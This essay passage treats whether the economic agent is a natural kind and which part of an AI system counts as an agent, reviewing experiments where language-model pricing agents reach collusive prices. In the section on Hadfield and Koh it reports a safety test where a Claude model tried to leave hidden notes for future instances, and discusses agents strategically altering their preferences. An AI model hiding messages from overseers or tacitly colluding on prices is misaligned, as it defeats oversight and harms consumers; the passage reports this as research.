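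The economic agent already has a precise definition, but having a utility function isn't an essence in this sense. A utility function explains an agent's choices only if mentalists are right that it describes psychological states that cause them, and even then it would not explain the choices of agents without minds. Ross says that a starfish pursues prey and flees predators because natural selection has given its motor system suitable dispositions to respond directly to its surroundings. A large firm may respond profitably to a change in demand although no person or machine in it worked out the strategy, which is spread across the habits of many branch offices. The starfish and the firm share no internal feature that explains why both behave consistently, so the economic agent fails this test, and the failure matters more here.

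Firms raise another difficulty, because they depend on what people believe. The philosopher John Searle observed that a piece of paper is money only if people accept it as money. Amie Thomasson argued that this leaves scientists little to discover about the nature of many institutions. If a community's rule determines what counts as money, the community can't be wrong about what makes something money, though it could be wrong about what makes something copper.

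Muhammad Ali Khalidi objects that synthetic chemicals, genetically engineered plants and artificially selected animals are real even though they too owe their existence to human minds. Chemists made nylon on purpose but still had to measure its strength, and breeders who wanted a long, low dog did not choose to give dachshunds bad backs. Francesco Guala similarly argues that people can be wrong about what counts as money. In a hyperinflation, for example, they may go on calling banknotes money after shopkeepers have stopped taking them.

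The word "constructed" has two senses here. Economists constructed the concept of an agent, and founders constructed each firm, but neither group can make a particular firm fit the concept just by deciding that it does. If the three directors with circular majorities voted unanimously to declare their board's preferences consistent, the majorities would still be circular. The economic agent therefore passes any version of the test that nylon passes.

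### A cluster with a mechanism

Richard Boyd proposed a standard that suits living things better. He defined a natural kind as a cluster of properties that regularly occur together, along with a mechanism that keeps them together. Robins, for example, tend to have red breasts and a characteristic song and way of nesting. These properties go together because robins share ancestry and interbreed. A member of the kind need not have every property in the cluster, so a robin with a white breast is still a robin.

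An economic agent's cluster of properties might consist of having preferences without cycles, buying less of a good when its price rises, and keeping to a plan when nothing relevant has changed. Credit ratings and neighbours' disapproval help to hold these properties together in people, creditors and rivals do so in firms, and natural selection does so in starfish. Because these mechanisms differ, on a strict reading of Boyd economists are using one name for several kinds.

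A defender of the single kind could describe all these pressures as one mechanism, in which inconsistency wastes resources and whatever wastes resources tends to change or disappear. This account predicts that we should find agents where the stakes are high, choices are frequent, and mistakes soon become obvious. It would help to explain why telephone companies bidding for radio frequencies resemble the model more closely than students comparing imaginary holidays do. But the pressure is weak in much of life, because inconsistency in small choices, such as which snacks to buy, wastes too little to bankrupt anyone, even over decades.

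The cluster of properties that economic agents share is also small. If we know that a starfish and a firm are both agents, we can expect each to respond consistently when something it pursues becomes scarcer, but we can't infer how far ahead either plans or whether it would gamble to avoid a loss. In Mill's terms, economic agents have more in common than white things but far less than samples of phosphorus. Boyd's standard supports treating firms in a competitive industry as a kind, and perhaps borrowers in a modern economy, but it only weakly supports treating economic agents as a whole as one.

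### Kinds for a purpose

John Dupré holds that we can legitimately classify the same things in many ways, and that the right way depends on what we want to do. The economic agent easily meets this standard, since economists have used it to design auctions and explain trade.

Frasser and Guzmán-Castro go further and recommend giving up the search for a single standard for natural kinds. They think philosophers have misdiagnosed economics because they began with a general theory of natural kinds and paid too little attention to economists' aims. In their view, Boyd's theory and its rivals each describe what some scientists do in some settings. Scientists sometimes want a class that supports many generalisations, and sometimes want one generalisation that covers very different things with a common function. The economic agent suits the second aim well.

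Their main example is the American cost-of-living index. In the 1940s the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked the price of a fixed basket of goods. Unions complained that this no longer measured the cost of living, because the quality of goods and people's buying habits were changing drastically. The Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices, wanted to keep the basket fixed because that made price rises easier to follow. The bureau sided with the office, partly for political reasons. Each method suited a reasonable question, and economists face a similar choice with households. To forecast total spending on food, an economist may do best to treat a couple as one agent, but must treat them as two to find out who goes hungry.

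But usefulness is a dangerously easy standard to meet. Frasser and Guzmán-Castro also discuss Walter Willcox, a statistician at the US Census Bureau around 1900. His racial comparisons lent scientific authority to claims that Black Americans were inferior, and politicians found such work very useful. A classification's success should depend on how the world is as well as on what its users want, a requirement that Frasser and Guzmán-Castro find in other recent work on kinds. For the economic agent to meet this requirement, utility functions have to capture something that exists whether or not an economist is looking for it.

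### A pattern without a place in the head

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what that something might be. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of his chapter "True Believers", sets out three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, as for a rock sliding down a slope. We can assume it will work as designed, as most of us do with a computer. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In a 1988 abstract, which PsychTable's *Intentional Stance* reproduces, Dennett says that anything we can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

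Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are a real pattern in human behaviour, one that exists whether or not anyone notices it. He asks us to imagine Martians so clever that they can predict human society particle by particle, without ever thinking of us as wanting anything. They would miss this pattern even though their predictions were all correct.

According to his 1991 article "Real Patterns", a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them piece by piece, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a café records whether a regular customer buys coffee or tea on 1,000 mornings, writing 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. The record takes 1,000 binary digits, or bits. The prices of coffee and tea change daily, and anyone who reads the record already has a list of those prices.

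Now suppose she buys coffee whenever it costs at most 50p more than tea, except on 20 mornings. We can replace the record with this rule and a list of the exceptions. Stating the rule might take 100 bits. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough to identify any one of the 1,000 mornings, so listing the 20 exceptions takes 200 bits. The new description takes 300 bits in total, and we can recover every purchase from it. If she had tossed a coin each morning instead, the rule would fail about 500 times, and listing those exceptions would take about 5,000 bits, which is longer than the record itself.

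The customer's preference for coffee, even at up to 50p extra, is a real pattern in this sense. It may or may not correspond to a similar pattern in her brain. Dennett regards that as a separate empirical question, and says we can doubt the pattern in her brain without doubting the one in her behaviour.

Ross has built on this idea for thirty years. In *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics*, Ross (1995) replied to Rosenberg, who had come to see economics as a conceptual inquiry, closer to mathematics than to an empirical science. Ross agreed with most philosophers that economics is empirical, but argued that they needed to revise their view of what its objects are. His 2005 book challenged the everyday picture of the mind that economics seems to rely on. *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics?* (2008) finds that this challenge rests largely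 on Dennett. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) argues that Dennett's stance offers the best defence of the core methods of mainstream microeconomics, and that economics shows how the stance can work as a basis for behavioural science.

This lets Ross be a realist about agents without looking for preferences in anyone's head. The two ticket programs have the same preferences because the same short description fits what they buy, and their code explains how each produces the pattern. Ross can also accept half of Rosenberg's argument. Perhaps no class of inner states has uniform causes and effects, but economists don't need such a class if preferences are patterns in behaviour.

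### Allowing for mistakes

A strict revealed preference theorist has to say that the customer wanted tea on each of the 20 unusual mornings when she chose it, but she may have been half asleep. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, reject the idea that every choice expresses what the chooser is aiming at. People's choices are too noisy and inconsistent for that, so economists need to build an account of error into the model they use to estimate preferences.

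A common way to do this is to let the probability of choosing the better option depend on how much better it is:

probability of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/s))

where d is the difference in value between the two options and s is the amount of noise. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, the person takes the better option 88% of the time. If s is 5, they do so only 55% of the time. Economists can then look for the preferences and the level of noise that make the observed choices most probable, and calculate how uncertain the estimates are.

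Harrison and Ross apply their "quantitative intentional stance" to risk. Two people, Carol and Dan, might each value an even chance of £100 or nothing at £25. Carol's utility is the square root of the money, so the gamble gives her an average utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as £25 for certain. Dan's utility equals the money, but he pessimistically treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as 25%, so the gamble is worth 0.25 × £100 = £25 to him. Carol fits expected utility theory, while Dan fits rank-dependent utility theory, which is more general and allows such weighting of probabilities.

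This gamble can't distinguish them, but another can. An even chance of £100 or £36 is worth £64 to Carol, because her average utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. It is worth only 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 36 = £52 to Dan. Experimenters therefore offer each person many gambles. In *Models of Risk Preferences* (2023), Harrison and Ross describe laboratory work by Harrison and Todd Swarthout, who had hundreds of people choose between gambles for real money and compared how well several theories fitted each person's choices. Rank-dependent utility fitted the largest number of people best, followed by expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory, a popular rival that treats losses differently from gains, did poorly.

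Estimates like these can also help economists judge other decisions. Suppose Carol and Dan each own £100, have an even chance of losing £64 of it, and can insure against the loss for £40. Insurance would leave each with £60 for certain. Carol would be worse off with this than with the risk, while Dan would be better off. If both buy it, Harrison and Ross would count a welfare gain for Dan and a loss for Carol, since her estimated preferences imply that she should have refused.

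This partly answers Rosenberg. The economist still has to assume that people maximise something, but can compare rival accounts of what they maximise and report a margin of error. Judging the insurance choice is riskier, because if every mismatch counts as Carol's mistake, no insurance decision could ever show that the economist has misjudged her. Harrison and Ross reply that, once a careful statistical analysis has used the available evidence, nobody could know anything more relevant to the choice. That may be true, but the decision to buy insurance is itself evidence of what Carol wants, so the analysis has to include it.

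### Patterns that come too cheaply

If we describe the options finely enough, even a customer who chooses by tossing a coin has a consistent ranking, with coffee on top on 1 March and tea on top on 2 March. But this ranking needs an entry for every morning, so it is no shorter than a record of the customer's choices. It therefore fails Dennett's test, and the test gives economists a reason not to make every inconsistent chooser count as consistent by redescribing the options.

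The test doesn't exclude enough, however. The record of a stone that lies in a field for 1,000 mornings is very short, and someone could describe it as a preference for staying put. But the stone's weight explains the record just as briefly, and also lets us predict what will happen if somebody kicks it. Becker's random consumer raises the same problem. Its average purchases fit a utility function, but "spends half its income on each good, on average" describes them at least as well, so preferences add nothing. Preferences are useful only where they describe behaviour better than the other short descriptions we have.

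That makes agency depend somewhat on who is doing the predicting, since the Martians would find human preferences as unnecessary as we find the stone's. Dennett accepts this, but how well a given description works doesn't depend on the observer.

Two descriptions that work equally well are harder to deal with. Suppose another rule for the café customer sets different price limits for weekdays and weekends. It takes 200 bits to state but leaves only 10 exceptions, which take another 100, so the total is again 300 bits. Under the first rule she made 20 mistakes, but under the new one she made only 10, and at least half of the purchases that had looked like mistakes were what she wanted. We can't determine from the record which description is right, although data from more weekends might settle it.

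Dennett would say that if no evidence ever separated the two, there would be no deeper fact about what she preferred. He thinks this indeterminacy is objective, because both descriptions do fit her behaviour equally well. He also expects it to shrink as a system becomes more complicated. A simple thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it differently, so there is little reason to say that it wants warmth in particular. It is much harder to reinterpret the behaviour of someone who also chooses where to live, what to wear and when to light a fire.

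Current estimates of risk preferences don't fully settle how to classify a person. Harrison and Ross report simulations by Brian Monroe, who points out that someone like Dan may be mistaken for someone like Carol if his choices are noisy enough. This mistake mainly changes the estimated size of a welfare gain or loss, and less often makes a gain look like a loss or the reverse. Morten Lau, Hong Il Yoo and Hongming Zhao applied two theories to the same data and found that preferences appeared stable over time under expected utility theory but not under cumulative prospect theory. An economist who wants to predict next year's choices from this year's therefore has to decide which result to trust.

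A pattern can also be real for a group but not for any of its members. Suppose a third of people give too much weight to the worst outcome of a gamble, a third to the best, and a third to neither. Harrison and Ross note that someone who pools their choices may conclude that people give too much weight to both, although no one in the group does. The pooled pattern might predict lottery ticket sales well enough, but an adviser who applied it to each customer would be wrong every time. Ross can welcome this result, since he thinks economics is mainly about markets, but it limits what economists can infer about one agent from the behaviour of many.

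### Agents who learn the theory

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that classifying people differs from classifying copper because people can find out how others classify them, and may change as a result. The classification then has to change too. Hacking called this process looping. His best-known example was multiple personality. When the diagnosis became common in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. As patients and doctors learned what to expect, the number grew, and within about a decade the average was seventeen.

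Credit ratings work in a similar way. A lender sorts people into good and bad risks, and borrowers who learn what improves their rating start doing it. Some become more prudent in general, so the lender's category describes them better. Others only learn to look prudent, and the rating becomes a worse guide to whether they will repay.

Ross welcomes the first effect. He tells readers that they can improve their prospects by learning some economic theory and using it in their own planning. A company that hires game theorists to prepare its bid does the same, and brings its behaviour closer to the theory. In such cases economic theory is part of the mechanism that holds the cluster together, much as breeders' ideas of a good dachshund help to keep dachshunds alike. This is unusual for a natural kind but not disqualifying.

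Unlike dachshunds, though, which can't read the breed standard, people can read economics and respond in ways that nobody planned. Economists may therefore have to repeat their studies of borrowers or bidders as knowledge of the theory spreads, a problem that biologists studying starfish don't have.

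## Which part of an AI system should a model treat as the agent?

When Ross calls the economic agent a construction, he means the concept, whereas an AI system is a manufactured product, even if it is a language model that has learned from economics textbooks. An economist who studies a market where software sets the prices finds that software already there, just as she finds shopkeepers and firms. Whether the concept of an agent fits the software depends on how it behaves, not on whether somebody manufactured it.

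It is harder to say what "it" is. A large language model is a network that learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then, with further training, to follow instructions. A language agent is a program that uses such a model to plan and carry out actions. If a shop gets a language agent to set its prices, the economic agent might be:

- the trained network, which is the same for every customer of the company that developed it
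- a persona, which is a character with consistent traits that the network produces, such as a cautious store manager called Max
- one running copy, with the instructions, tools and memory that the shop has given it
- a team of copies that divide the work among themselves
- the shop, which uses the software much as it uses a till

Philosophers have drawn up a similar list of candidates for the mind in an AI system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a survey by David Chalmers, whose candidates include a particular piece of hardware, the model as it runs in one conversation, and what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to another model. Chalmers favours the thread. Lawyers face the same problem when they ask who is liable for what an AI agent does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a single conversation may move between processors in data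 centres on several continents. An economist can identify Ann by her body, but an AI system has no equally convenient feature that settles which part of it is the agent.

A persona can also disappear while the system that produces it keeps running. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments on long-running agents. After the researchers removed the text that kept the persona in place, some agents continued to converse in an apparently appropriate way but identified themselves as the underlying model. An economist who had assigned a utility function to Max might find that Max had disappeared while the system kept changing the shop's prices.

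We can choose between these candidates as Ross does, by asking what we want to explain. If thousands of shops raise their prices on the day a developer updates its network, the network is a good choice of agent. If we want to know why one shop cut its prices on Tuesday, we should probably look at the copy of the network running for that shop, including its record of what the rival charged on Monday. If we want to know why shops buy this software, the agents are the shops. These choices don't conflict, but they can lead to different predictions about the same market.

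### Two shops, one model

Suppose two shops let the same language model set their prices. Each shop charges either a high price or a low one, and its daily profit depends on what its rival does:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges high | 8 | 2 |
| Shop charges low | 10 | 5 |

If the agents are two independent programs that meet only once, we should expect low prices. Each program earns more by charging a low price, whatever its rival does, so each shop makes 5.

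Independent programs that meet every day may do better. A program that undercuts its rival gains 2 today, but if the rival responds by charging the low price forever, the undercutter loses 3 on every later day. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable if the program weights each day's profit at 40% or more of the previous day's. Both high and low prices can last under these conditions.

If the agent is instead one policy that runs twice, it can't undercut itself. It makes the same decision for both shops, so the only possible results are 8 each and 5 each. It should charge the high price, even on a single day.

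If the two firms are the agents, they choose software and let it set prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models sellers this way: each seller picks a prompt, and the language model then carries out a fixed policy. Suppose each of our two shops chooses one of two programs and runs it for ten days. One program always charges the low price, and the other starts high and then copies the rival's last price. If both shops use the copying program, they earn 80 each. If both use the low-price program, they earn 50 each. If they choose differently, the shop with the low-price program earns 55 and the other earns 47. Each shop therefore does best by choosing the same program as its rival. The shops no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, but each has to guess what the other will choose, and a salesman who visits both could strongly influence the outcome.

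The prediction for one policy running twice assumes, perhaps wrongly, that copies of a network treat their decisions as one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine language models in a one-off game with the same structure as ours. When told nothing about the other player, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always made the selfish choice. The models were then told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. At 100%, six of the nine always cooperated. GPT-5.4 mini never did, and tended to reason that the other player was a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when the stated similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores.

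Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium that covers everything from strangers to exact copies. Let *b* be the chance, as one player sees it, that the other will make the same change of plan. If both shops charge high and one considers charging low, it expects 5 with probability *b* and 10 otherwise. High prices are stable if

5*b* + 10(1 − *b*) ≤ 8

which means that *b* must be at least 0.4. Low prices are stable only if *b* is at most 0.5, so above that only high prices will do.

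We got the same 40% for patient rivals because the calculation is the same. If the program charges a low price, it expects a rival to retaliate with a low price tomorrow, or its copy to charge a low price today. An economist who sees only two shops with steady high prices therefore can't tell which model is right. She could learn more by announcing a last day of trading. Patient rivals have no reason to keep their prices high on that day, whereas a single policy should still do so.

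Telling a model that it is playing against itself can make it less cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player could keep points or put them into a shared pot. In their first study, models instructed to look after the common good contributed less when told they were playing against themselves, while models given selfish instructions often contributed more. The effects were much smaller when the instructions were reworded. Copies of a model therefore don't automatically form one agent, and an economist who treats them as one needs evidence about how they behave together.

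### What happened when programs set prices

Economists had studied pricing programs before language models could set prices well. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known experiment. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how profitable each price will be in each situation and revises its estimates after every round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. Two such programs, which started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate, ended up with prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other, the other responded by cutting its own price, and then both returned to high prices.

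This looks like the behaviour of our patient rivals, but other economists dispute that. Some have shown that the programs can appear to collude because they stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Q-learners also need hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to learn to collude, and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that their collusion is fragile when they are matched with new rivals, because each has adapted to the one it trained with.

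There is also some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives the increase as 28%.

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put copies of GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms and told them to maximise long-run profit. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they tested two prompts, running the market 21 times with each prompt for 300 rounds per run. They did not mention coordination in either prompt. In one, they stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits, and in the other, they pointed out that undercutting the competitor could increase sales. The agents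 settled on prices above the competitive level, partly because they tried to avoid price wars. The choice of prompt made a considerable difference.

GPT-4 was playing against itself, so perhaps it colluded because both firms used the same network. The best test of this so far is Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Lee simulated a four-firm market using 11 combinations of cheap models from four developers, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. Every firm got the same instructions, a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes it had written to itself, but wasn't told which models its rivals used. A firm could gain a lot by undercutting the others. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05 and one cut its price to 1.50, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34, while the others' would fall to 0.08.

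Lee measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Four copies of Claude reached 79%, four of Gemini 72%, and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT gained nothing because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

If copies of a network were a single competent agent, all four of these markets should have been close to 100%. Mixing the models should also have broken up the collusion, but the mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from the others. Only the market with one firm for each model was significantly less collusive than the average market of copies. It therefore seems better to treat each running copy as an agent, at least when the copies don't know about one another.

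Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. That is true within this experiment, where only the network varied between firms. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents read and how they set prices, in a market where customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round could keep prices high against agents of the same type. Other agents read a summary of their own past profits and, every 25 rounds, stated how often to charge each price. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

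So the trained network alone is too small a unit to explain prices in these markets. The agent's behaviour also depends on the shop's choice of what the model remembers and what form its answers take, and on the instructions the model is given. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents instructed to be patient raised prices, as our calculations suggest they could. When patient agents were also instructed not to collude, they ended up pricing about as low as short-sighted ones.

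The network becomes a better unit over longer periods, because its developer may retrain it on its customers' results. Cao and Hu model this process. In our example, suppose that whatever the model advises one shop, there is an 80% chance that it gives the other shop the same advice. A shop that follows advice to charge high then earns 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 on average, and one that follows advice to charge low earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. A developer who retrains the model on these results will make it recommend high prices more often. If the chance of matching advice is only 60%, high prices earn 5.6 and low prices earn 7, so retraining will make the model recommend low prices more often.

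The shops can collude without anyone wanting high prices in both. Shops generally prefer software that gives the same answer every time, and Cao and Hu show that this preference for reliability can tip the market into collusion. Their theorem concerns a simplified market and assumes that the shops follow the software's advice. But it describes a case in which a modeller who examined each shop's copy of the software separately would miss the cause.

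### Advisers, workers and programs that read each other

Most AI systems advise someone who then decides what to do, and economists have traditionally modelled them as a technology that lowers costs or supplies information. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) argues that it is increasingly useful to model such a system as an agent, because it resembles a human consultant. It has information that its user lacks and can choose among many possible replies. Its training also makes it act as though it were maximising preferences of its own, which the user doesn't control and may not share.

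Immorlica and colleagues model a game in which each player can exchange messages with an AI before acting. The player's payoff depends on what all the players do, minus the cost of the consultation. The AI's payoff depends only on the facts and on the conversation. Unlike a consultant, who might want a project to succeed because it would look good on a CV, the AI has no stake in what happens after the conversation ends. If its training rewards it for seeming helpful, it may stress whatever is most surprising about a product. They give an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such an adviser even though everything it says is true.

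They also consider a user who asks an AI to find or produce something. Suppose a shopkeeper wants an advertisement. A funny one would be worth 10 to her and a plain one 7, but the developer has built in a penalty of 6 for jokes that might offend. The AI compares 10 − 6 = 4 with 7 and writes the plain one. If the shopkeeper realises this, she can exaggerate by saying the funny one is worth 14 to her. The AI then compares 14 − 6 = 8 with 7 and writes the funny one. Exaggerating can backfire when she doesn't know what the AI can produce.

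A sceptic could say that the shopkeeper is just correcting for a known bias, as a cook does with an oven that runs cool. Immorlica and colleagues can accept this, since they treat a tool as a special case of an agent, with trivial preferences. Their approach requires that describing the system as having preferences makes it easier to predict, which is probably true of a system that can write almost any advertisement.

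Their AI has what they call limited agency, because the user can always ignore it. They expect economists to want models that give AI agents more power if people delegate more decisions. Pricing software, by contrast, usually posts the price itself, and the owner's only veto may be to switch it off at the end of a bad month.

A team of copies may be the natural unit to treat as the agent in the market for AI labour. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models an AI agent as a worker with abilities, costs and a reputation. Unlike a human, it can do many jobs at once, because its owner can copy it. All these jobs affect one reputation, so if one copy does bad work for a client, other clients may offer less for the other copies' work.

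Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more doubtful that economists can simply put AI systems into existing models. They accept that developers build these systems to optimise, much like the textbook agent. But developers can't fully specify what they want, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers everything, and nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising.

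They also expect some assumptions of game theory to fail. One is that players can't see how their rivals will decide. Programs might be able to read each other's code, and Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose each of our shops submits the program "charge high if the rival's program is identical to this one, and otherwise charge low". Both charge high and earn 8 each. If one shop changes its program in any way, the other charges low, and the first can earn at most 5. High prices are now an equilibrium even if the shops meet only once, which is impossible for independent players in the ordinary game.

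Game theorists also usually assume that a player's memory and preferences are fixed. An AI agent might avoid recording something because ignorance would give it an advantage, or leave messages for later copies. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which a Claude model, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. An agent might also change its own preferences partway through a game if a successor with different preferences would better serve its present aims. The man who stopped liking coffee was already an awkward case for a theory that identifies agents by their utility functions, and an agent that changes its preferences strategically is a harder one.

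People could choose preferences for their AI agents for the same purpose. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets a better one, so each side would like a stubborn representative. Employers can't set exactly how stubborn a person is, but they may be able to do so with a program. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone chooses a stubborn program, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over. They also suggest that a company could enable "backdoor collusion" by selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. To model that case, we need to treat the seller of the software as an agent too.

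The number of agents also matters to ordinary shoppers. If thousands of people let AI assistants buy for them, the assistants will sometimes misjudge what their owners want. In a large market these mistakes cancel out if they are independent and have no overall bias, so prices still reflect what people want. If the assistants are all copies of one network, they may make the same mistake at the same time. Hadfield and Koh therefore think prices could become misleading.

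### When the model stands for a person

Some economists experiment on language models for a different reason, to learn about people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call a language model used this way *homo silicus*. They think it can roughly model people because it learned from so much human writing. In one experiment they revisited a 1986 survey in which about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They told GPT-4 that it was a socialist, a libertarian or something in between, and tried new prices from $16 to $100. GPT-4 judged the increases more harshly when given a left-wing persona, and it generally judged larger increases to be less fair.

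Here the agent is the persona, which stands for a kind of person. The same network produced both the socialist and the libertarian, so we can't infer from either answer what the network itself favours, if it favours anything, or how GPT-4 would price shovels if it ran the shop. Horton and colleagues say they aim to understand humans, and that studying the models' own behaviour is a separate line of research.

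Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested the approach, starting with a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. A player who doesn't think about the other asks for 20. One who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote prompts that described different depths of reasoning, and chose the mixture that made GPT-4o's answers most like those of people who had played the game in an earlier study.

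They then created 883,320 new games by changing features such as the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus. They picked 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the mixture of personas gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a leading psychological model of how people play such games.

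This is good evidence that prompts based on some theory can turn a language model into a useful model of people, but almost no evidence about what GPT-4o prefers. Manning and Horton selected the prompts because the answers resembled human ones, and the version without special instructions, the closest thing in the experiment to the system's own behaviour, predicted people worse. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a system makes consistent choices when it isn't playing someone else.

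### Is agency in the system at all?

Some sociologists locate agency in how people treat a system rather than in any of its parts. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency isn't a property of a network or program, so it makes no sense to say that AI models have more of it every year. People treat something as an agent when they hold it to account, which includes praising or blaming it, asking it for reasons, and expecting it to meet obligations. Timaite and Castelle ask, for example, whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one back. Whether people treat a system as an agent varies with the observer and the situation. In one study, some people who talked to a chatbot thought of it as an agent and others didn't.

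They also suspect that companies benefit from calling a product an "agent" that acts by itself, because the maker can then try to shift the blame onto it when something goes wrong. They would rather have society decide explicitly what such systems may do and who is responsible for them, as California has done by granting and withdrawing permission for driverless cars.

An economist can reply that her concept of an agent doesn't require accountability. Ross counts a starfish as an economic agent, though nobody holds it to account. In Lee's experiment, the firms had the same instructions and the same customers, yet markets of Claude copies made most of a monopolist's extra profit while markets of DeepSeek copies made about a quarter of it. Observers' attitudes to the programs don't explain that difference. Timaite and Castelle distinguish accountability from flexibility, which includes the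 ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Pricing experiments are about flexibility, and researchers can measure at least some of it without deciding who is accountable.

But the objection does count against scoring each network's agency. In Bichler and colleagues' work, prices were high or low depending on what the agents could remember and whom they played against, so even flexibility isn't a property of the network alone.

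An economist may treat a running copy of a model as the agent because that best explains the prices, but it doesn't follow that the copy, or the shop that uses it, should be legally responsible for them. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled highest, while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A regulator who fined the shop that led prices up would be fining one that gained less from the increase than the shops that followed it.

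## Do AI systems choose as if they had stable preferences?

In the pricing experiments, researchers told the models to make profits, so the results can't show what a model would choose without a given goal. To find that out, researchers offer a model many choices without giving it a goal and check whether its answers contradict one another. Recent models usually answer consistently when every question has the same form, but less consistently when the form changes. There is little evidence so far that they work harder for the outcomes their answers favour.

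### Testing purchases for contradictions

Suppose two goods cost 1 and 2, and a buyer takes 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). This bundle costs 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, whereas (4, 2) would have cost 8 and left money to buy more. If more is better, the purchase reveals that the buyer ranks (2, 4) above (4, 2). The next day the prices are 2 and 1, and the buyer takes (4, 2) for 10 when (2, 4) would have cost 8. This reveals the opposite ranking, so, as with Ann and Bob's household, no utility function on which more is better fits both purchases.

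Purchases can also contradict each other through a chain. If someone buys x when y is affordable, and on another day buys y when z is affordable, their choices rank x at least as high as z. They violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if they also buy z on a day when x costs less than z. The same applies to longer chains.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, always increasing and concave utility function fits them all (concave means, roughly, that further helpings add less and less). An economist can therefore test whether 25 purchases fit such a function without first guessing its shape. Usually many functions will fit, however, and the theorem implies nothing about how the buyer decided.

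Few people satisfy GARP over a long series of purchases. In the data that *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses to forecast demand, only 20 of 154 consumers did so across 50 budgets. Economists therefore also measure how serious the contradictions are. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they ignore rejected bundles that would have saved the buyer less than a certain share of what they spent, and raise that share until the contradictions disappear. The index is 1 minus that share. Our buyer could have saved 20% each day, so the score is 0.8. A consistent buyer scores 1, and the 154 consumers averaged 0.870.

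Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each round it divided 100 points between two goods. The pair was two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each test had 25 rounds with random prices, and they ran 100 tests for each pair. They also gave the tasks to 347 people.

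GPT satisfied GARP in 95 of the 100 tests about risk, 89 about time, 81 about sharing and 92 about food. It could hardly have done this by luck, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. But its scores fell when Chen and colleagues gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and also when they offered 11 bundles to pick from instead of letting GPT divide the points freely.

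| Average efficiency score | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original version | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, original version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
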